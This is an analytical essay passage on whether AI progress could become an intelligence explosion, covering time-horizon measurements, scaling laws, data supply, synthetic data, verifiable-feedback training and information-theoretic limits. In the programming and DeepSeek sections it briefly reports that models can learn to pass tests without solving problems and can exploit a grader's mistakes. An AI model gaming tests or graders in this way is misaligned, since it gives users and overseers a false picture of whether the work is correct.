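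The name "time horizon" misleads many people. In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are how long a person would need for the task, and the system usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

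A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like these, however long they were. But it might still be unable to learn from a few examples, keep learning after training or have an original idea. Ord therefore doubts that the time horizon is the right tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. More recently the doubling time has been about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Annual growth has therefore risen from roughly threefold to eightfold. If the measurements are right, growth has accelerated, but a switch from one exponential rate to a faster one isn't a singularity. When METR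 compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, though those data cover only the beginning of the faster growth.

The measurements have also been approaching their upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, because the set contained too few tasks of that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of abilities relevant to AI research, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests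 useful.

Even within software tasks, a tenfold longer horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model family improved at a steady rate, its horizon would lengthen quickly up to thirty minutes, and then its progress would seem to slow down.

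The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post with mostly AI-written code, allowed for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves the time between doublings unchanged. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to better professionals. If it did, the estimates would be off by different amounts at different task lengths, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

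AI agents do much worse on ordinary work than the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 estimates that its agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents therefore had an even chance of success on tasks of at most a few hours, when the best results on METR's tasks had already passed 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon at 80 percent reliability on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve. But his comparison is a good reason not to use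 the METR curve to forecast how much research AI can do unaided.

### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, five points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores had already been rising faster since late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. The new score was above even that faster trend, though Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is "just one data point".

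A new method of calculating the index gives a sense of its precision. Epoch AI now estimates a 72 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. That leaves more than a one in four chance that the ranking is wrong, so small differences between leading models don't mean much. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Acceleration also depends on which abilities people measure. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures that focus on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on both, and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

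METR has found a larger acceleration at Anthropic. On the index of benchmarks that the company uses, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate was 1.7 before METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders also can't examine more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors.

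Even if the figure is exactly right, a single change of pace is compatible with three kinds of growth. An index that rose by ten points a year and now rises by nineteen might continue at nineteen, speed up every year without ever becoming infinite, or be heading for a singularity.

### Why data can't prove that growth is singular

More measurements would help but could never settle the matter. In the example with the one-month minimum, the singular curve and the ordinary one are identical for the first 46.5 months and differ only after that. Even with perfect instruments, an observer could watch the process for 97 percent of the time to the supposed singularity and not be able to tell which curve it was on.

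This is because both of Ord's conditions concern infinite sums, and no finite part of an infinite sum determines whether the rest has a limit. Data can't rule out a singularity either, because progress that looks disappointing for years could still become singular if later rounds shortened quickly enough. METR similarly points out that if you fit a levelling-off curve to data that haven't started to level off, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

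Observers can draw stronger conclusions if they assume a particular equation. If growth followed *kAᵖ*, they could estimate *p* and check whether it was above 1. But if *p* were 1.01 and the first doubling took four months, growth would reach infinity after about 48 years, with each doubling only 0.7 percent shorter than the one before. After ten doublings, the doubling time would have fallen by less than 7 percent. Reasonable choices about how to analyse METR's data can shift the estimated doubling time by nearly that much.

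Even when growth is clearly accelerating, the equation determines whether it becomes infinite in finite time. Ord considers a measure *A* that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* is about 310 times its starting value after a year and about 81 million times after two, but it never becomes infinite, though many people would expect it to.

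Ord still counts a measured *p* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a *p* below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also track how long each round of improvement takes and how quickly that time is falling, which is a more direct measurement. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report these generation times, especially for training new models from scratch and for reinforcement learning. Companies could measure them without first defining or quantifying intelligence.

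## Whether the supply of data limits AI progress

The second assumption behind the informational singularity is that progress depends mainly on getting more information. Language models are a good test of this assumption because researchers have measured how much a model gains from more text and estimated how much text people have written. They can therefore work out roughly what would happen if developers ran out of text. Running out would matter less in fields where a computer can check an AI system's answers, because there the system can learn from its own attempts.

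### What more text is worth

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data it learns from. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at the AI company DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

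*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that come from the experiments. Each of the three terms describes a different source of surprise:

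- *E* is the surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor. Nobody can be certain how a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" will continue.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra surprise that comes from the model being too small to capture every pattern.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra surprise that comes from the model having seen too little text.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Most companies had chosen larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla using as much compute as Gopher, but with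 a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects, it answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

This is good evidence that the models of the time were trained on too little data for their size. But the experiment shows the value of balancing data and model size, not that data matters more than compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following the rule would use about ten times as much text and ten times as many parameters.

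The published constants later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the colours of the dots on a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One of the original lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. For a model like Chinchilla, the data term is about 0.14 with the old constants and about 0.075 with the corrected ones, so the mistake nearly doubled the estimated effect of limited data.

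The corrected formula still gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that one ratio works at many scales because α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows.

### A bigger model with the same text

With the corrected constants, the formula is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

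The first row of the table is Chinchilla. The model then gets larger while the amount of training text stays the same, until the last row, where both increase. Losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
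| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by 0.020. Even an infinitely large model would do slightly worse than one with 700 billion parameters trained on ten times as much text. The constants are too uncertain for the third decimal place to mean much, but the original constants rank these two models the same way.

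A fixed supply of text limits what a developer can gain from a bigger model. A fixed model size limits the gain from more text in the same way, since a model with 70 billion parameters would never get below a loss of about 1.899, even with unlimited text. Because the formula treats the two inputs alike, it supports the modest claim that AI needs data, but not the claim that data is the main resource.

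The loss also measures only how well a model predicts text. A small fall in loss might come with a useful new ability or no noticeable change, and the formula doesn't show which.

### How much text people have written

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gave roughly 500 trillion tokens. They then adjusted this figure down to exclude text too poor to be useful, and up because models can train on good text several times. In the 2024 revision, the result was the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

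"Will We Run Out of Data?" compares the stock of public human-written text with the growth of training datasets and concludes that the largest datasets will match that stock in size between 2026 and 2032. This is later than the forecast in the paper's first version, where high-quality text was forecast to run out before 2026.

The date could come slightly earlier if developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also pay each time someone uses the model, so they have a good reason to train a smaller model on more data, since it is cheaper to run than a larger one trained on less.

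Two well-known models provide a rough check on the forecast. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion training tokens in March 2022, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used about 36 trillion in April 2025. If datasets kept growing at that pace, 26-fold in three years, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the spring of 2027. But some of Qwen3's text was synthetic, so the stock of human-written text should last somewhat longer. Chan and colleagues similarly expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

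With 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the corrected formula falls to about 0.011, a seventh of its value for Chinchilla. On this measure, models might gain little from more text, though running out of it would not make them worse. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, but it suggests that returns from general text would steadily diminish well before the text ran out.

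The average also hides large differences between subjects. There may be almost no public text in a language with a few thousand speakers, or about what an experienced surgeon does with her hands, and there has never been enough for either subject.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more training from a limited supply of data is to use it more than once. Developers have long done this with their best sources. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over.

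Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models on different amounts of text, repeating it a different number of times, and found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Beyond that, each pass was worth less. Their formula treats *U* tokens of unique text, repeated *R* times after the first pass, as equivalent to

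*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes about 10.6 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

Training on the same data several times gives a large one-off gain, but Villalobos and colleagues already included several passes in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so most of that gain can't be added to it. If datasets kept growing about threefold a year, even a further fourfold gain would cover little more than a year of growth.

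### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers can also have a model write new training text. The obvious danger is that the next model will learn the first one's mistakes.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The text got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

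When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one article in a thousand is about a particular village, and a model writes a thousand new articles with the right frequencies. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them will mention the village. If none do, the next model can't learn about it from them. Small errors in what each model learns add to the loss.

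In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation, and performance fell only slightly. This result received much less attention than the jackrabbit example, but it is more relevant to developers because they have no reason to discard their human-written text.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues developed the point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models on simple children's stories and compared two procedures:

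- In the first, each generation's synthetic stories replaced all the earlier ones, and the models got worse.
- In the second, the synthetic stories joined the original stories and all the earlier synthetic ones, and the models did not get worse.

They also proved a result for a simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replaces old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is half of the total in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Its errors count for less each time, and in this model the total error is at most

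1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because collapse depends on whether developers keep the original data. By the tenth generation of the second procedure, the dataset is ten times as large and takes correspondingly more compute to train on. The "real" stories in that experiment came from a collection that OpenAI's models had generated for earlier researchers. A fixed set of good examples therefore protected the later models even though models had generated those examples too.

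Avoiding collapse is also a fairly low standard. Neither experiment included a way to tell good synthetic stories from bad ones, and neither produced later models that were much better than the first. Developers need feedback to make that kind of improvement.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clear demonstration in its 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the researchers started with a model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate, and instead repeated these steps:

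1. Choose a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task that comes with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning.
3. Use a simple program to check the answers and give each attempt a reward.
4. Adjust the model to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn one point each, so the average reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems the model solves only some of the time.

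R1-Zero's average score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The researchers supplied questions and answers but not the reasoning connecting them, which is usually the expensive part to collect.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on human writing, because a model with no knowledge of algebra would have failed all 16 attempts at almost every problem and had nothing to learn from. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. For these problems, DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. No simple program can determine whether an essay is good, so for general writing the final R1 relied on models of human preferences, and the researchers kept that stage of training short.

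### What AI systems proved in 2026

Mathematicians can check even new theorems automatically. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, so confident writing that can mislead a human reader doesn't affect the result. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

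The biggest result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day on four grounds:

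1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

This is about as much certainty as a new theorem can have after one day, but official recognition will take longer. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

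An earlier result has had more human scrutiny. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant points lie where Riemann predicted, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. Outlook India reports that two mathematicians examined the work and that it also has a formally verifiable proof. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes how Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine has since confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and extended it.

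OpenAI's results vary more in how well they have been verified. In September the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can develop a singularity in finite time. This singularity is mathematical and has nothing to do with AI. The company also supplied a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that it doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution and that the paper describes a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

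In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists OpenAI had asked to review the proof accepted it after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes this type of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI has not supplied. If he is right, the Lean code could be correct and still not prove what the announcement implied.

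A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows, but the dispute shows that people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done this in advance.

OpenAI's largest release, also in October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* includes Lean proofs for many but not all of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. It corrected another 14, and a company representative said that about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The results without Lean proofs are best treated as promising claims.

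### What the proofs show about data

Proving the Riemann hypothesis required no new observations of the world. It took existing mathematics, computing power, a mathematician's guidance and a reliable way of finding mistakes. The proof is a counterexample to the view that progress depends chiefly on new data.

The August result came from a large search. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then directed about sixty copies of itself for a day and a half, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se pustila do řešení Riemannovy hypotézy*. Thirty copies explored new directions that led nowhere, thirteen checked results, and only two developed the central ideas. Thousands of numerical comparisons with known values helped expose errors. A search with this many failures is practical only if detecting each one takes little effort.

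OpenAI's figures support a similar conclusion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it got roughly one group of publishable results for every eleven problems. OpenAI estimates that a result took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro on average. If this figure leaves out the failures, and they took as long as the successes, each group would have taken more than thirty hours, which is still very little for a research paper.

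These results are weaker evidence about training, because neither company has published a full account of how it trained its models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the skill came from human text, synthetic problems or automatic checks. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland warned that claims that a single AI agent solved a problem from one prompt should count as unverified until others can repeat the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

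Existing ideas may still be a limit. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban might have finished the proof by the 1990s, which suggests that the missing input was skilled work. He sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off. But such guesses have a poor recent record. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

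### Programs, patients and proteins

Programming resembles mathematics in that a computer can check code by running it against a set of tests. But passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, and a programmer might test a hundred. A model that learns only from test results can therefore learn to pass the tests without solving the general problem. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks among the weaknesses of current systems. Tests also rarely measure whether a program is easy to use or whether other programmers can maintain it.

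Even a simple question in biology can take much longer to answer than a mathematical proof takes to check. One independent checker needed about 28 minutes for the entire Riemann proof, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Human cells in a laboratory dish typically take about a day to divide once, and a drug trial can take years.

Biological feedback is also noisy. Suppose 50 percent of patients recover without a new drug and 60 percent recover with it. Researchers would learn almost nothing from one patient's outcome. By a standard calculation, they would need about 390 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

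AI has nevertheless done very well in one part of biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Its developers then had an early version predict the shapes of some 350,000 more proteins and used its most confident predictions as additional training data. Synthetic data therefore helped in biology too, but only in addition to a large collection of careful measurements, and no comparable collection exists for most questions about health and disease.

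### Which input is scarcest

The scarcest input differs from one domain to another:

| Domain | Existing data | Time to check an attempt | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and writing | Vast, but developers may soon have used most public text | Seconds for a rough judgment, with no reliable automatic test | Reliable feedback, and data on rare subjects |
| Mathematics | Enough to start from | Usually minutes, once someone has written a correct formal statement | Compute for the search |
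| Programming | Vast | Seconds to hours | Tests that capture what users want |
| Biology and medicine | Good for a few problems, thin for most | Days to years | Feedback from experiments, which is also the missing data |

AI research is probably closest to programming, although its experiments use far more compute, which could itself become the scarce input.

The assumption that information is the main resource therefore fails in mathematics, where a system can get much further with the information people already have. It comes closest to being true in biology, but there the information has to come from cells and patients, and how fast it can be collected depends in large part on them. An AI system could become superhuman at mathematics without overcoming this limit, but a superintelligence would probably have to overcome it, because it would have to excel at biology too.

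## How much an AI can learn without new data from the world

Mathematicians can prove theorems and game-playing programs can improve by working through what they already have, without new observations, but researchers still have to test a new drug on patients. A dispute about the word "information" lies behind this difference. Some critics conclude that an AI system can't improve itself without fresh data, because two well-established theorems seem to show that a computer can't create information just by calculating.

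### Two limits on what computation can add

Suppose a speed camera takes a photograph so blurred that the last digit of a number plate is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. Identifying the car would take one more bit of information. Software can sharpen the image until the digit looks like a perfect 8, but the true digit will still be a 3 half the time.

This is an example of the data processing inequality. Let *X* be something in the world, *Y* the data about it, and *Z* anything that a program computes from *Y*. Then

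*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Processing can preserve or lose information about the source, but can't add any. The software may do better if it also uses a register of licensed cars, but then the register is part of the data. Similarly, a model that learns from a library and then writes a million new pages has added no Shannon information about the world outside the library.

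The second limit concerns programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A million zeros have a low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program could print them. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate the complexity exactly.

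It follows that a program without any input can't print something much more complex than itself. A ten-kilobyte program could run for a thousand years and fill every hard drive on Earth, but its output would contain only about ten kilobytes of algorithmic information.

### The case against closed self-improvement

What would make a model's successor better, and not just different? Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that self-training alone gives no answer. Suppose a company trains a new model only to predict the text that its old model writes. If *Q* is the old model's probability distribution over texts and *R* is the new one's, the average training penalty is

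*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*).

The first term is the surprise that no predictor of the old model's text could avoid. The second measures how far the successor's distribution *R* is from the old model's distribution *Q*, and is zero only when they match. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of the old model. If the old model gives a coin a 70 percent chance of heads when the true chance is 60 percent, a perfectly trained successor will also give it 70 percent. In practice the successor also picks up random errors, which can lead to model collapse.

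A little real data changes this. Suppose each generation learns from a mixture of the old model's output and correct data, and the share of correct data falls from a half to a third, a quarter and so on. After 99 generations the share is down to 1 percent, but the error has also fallen to 1 percent of its original size, and the coin's chance of heads has gone from 70 to 60.1 percent. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error shrinks toward zero only if the shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first series but not the second. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction to the stronger claim that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed minimum.

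They also tested closed and open loops in a small experiment. Each of 48 hidden rules, drawn from a set of 11,250, generated a string of zeros and ones. A program started with eight digits of the string and added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy in continuing the string | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current best rule | 54 percent | 2 percent |
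| The true string, at a random position | 99 percent | 88 percent |
| The true string, where the leading candidate rules disagreed most | 100 percent | 100 percent |

All three versions stayed consistent with every digit they had accepted, so checking consistency would not have revealed that the first had learned nothing. Information theory predicts this failure, because singling out one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the first version only ever had eight true digits.

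In the paper's subtitle, Zenil and colleagues go further and say that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". They use the term to mean building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing what follows from them. They include neural networks that do this, and they describe current leading models, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical. They also accept that a system can improve by proving theorems with a proof checker or by making code run faster, because something outside the model determines what counts as success. Their argument therefore rules out a self-improvement loop with no outside check, but training on verifiable feedback has such a check.

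### Learning Go from a page of rules

The rules of Go fit on a page. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with those rules and no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
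2. A search program uses these estimates to explore many possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and the actual result. The next search then starts from a better network.

By both limits, the program learned almost nothing. It needed no outside data, and the Kolmogorov complexity of the network it produced can't exceed that of the code and the starting number for its random choices by more than a constant. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise this puzzle about AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess in much the same way. They conclude that a measure by which AlphaZero learned almost nothing must leave something out.

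Both measures ignore how much computation is needed. An observer with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules of Go by working through every possible game, just as it could recover two primes from their product. No real player can work through that many games, but AlphaGo Zero carried out a small, well-chosen part of the calculation and stored the results in a form it could use during a game.

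### Information for an observer with limited computing power

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of information that accounts for limits on computation. Their example is an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, the message can contain a lot of information about the plans even if nobody can decrypt it.

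The new measure begins with a family of predictors, *V*, such as all the programs that some observer could afford to run. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is

*H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*).

The first term is the average surprise at *Y* for the best predictor in the family without access to *X*, and the second is the average surprise for the best predictor in the family with access to *X*. Suppose an encrypted message means either "attack" or "wait", with equal probability. It provides one bit of usable information to someone with the key and practically none to someone who can't break the code. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

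Processing can increase usable information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes about decryption. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict something, but not how much the observer has to learn in order to do so. For that, Finzi and colleagues introduce "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit. Choose the one with the smallest total of

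length of the program + average surprise at the data,

both in bits. The epiplexity is the length of that program. The other term is whatever still looks random to an observer with that much time. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any other. The string 01010101… has almost none either, because a short program predicts it perfectly. High epiplexity requires data that reward a long program, as ordinary text does.

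To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and watch its loss. A network that keeps improving for a long time is absorbing a lot of structure. In one experiment the data came from a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, and the network had to predict the row after 48 updates. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule, but the results differed greatly:

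- Under rule 15, the network soon predicted the outcome almost perfectly, so there was little to learn.
- Under rule 30, it made no progress, and the outcome looked random.
- Under rule 54, it kept improving as it trained, because the rule produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways.

Running a short program for longer can therefore produce either data worth learning from or only noise. This supports using synthetic data, but it also shows that generating a lot of it doesn't guarantee that any of it is worth learning from.

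The structure can disappear when the observer gets more computing power. In another test, networks had to learn many patterns to predict rule 54 in one go. Once they had enough compute to work through the updates one at a time, the short rule became the better description, and the epiplexity fell abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner has the simulator's code. But the code only helps a learner that has enough compute to run it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had the rules of Go from the start but still had to learn almost everything else.

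Epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure is useful for any particular task. The theory also proves less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data with growing epiplexity exist, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, which they call a very modest amount.

### Which part of the criticism survives

A model can learn from data that computers generate, although some critics say it can't. Zenil and colleagues don't make that claim, and one of their experiments suggests otherwise. They kept the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let a program search through more and more possible rules. Its accuracy in continuing the strings reached 75 percent, compared with 54 percent for a small neural network trained on the same digits. The search extracted more from the same digits, though it had an advantage because the correct rule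 was in the set it searched.

Two narrower claims still hold. A self-improving system needs some check other than its own judgment, and no amount of calculation can settle a question about the world that the existing data leave open.

Success at Go is a poor guide to success in biology. The rules of Go completely describe the game, so every game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself was a real game of Go. Nobody has a complete description of a human cell that is practical to simulate. An AI system that practised on an inaccurate simulation would learn the simulation's errors too.

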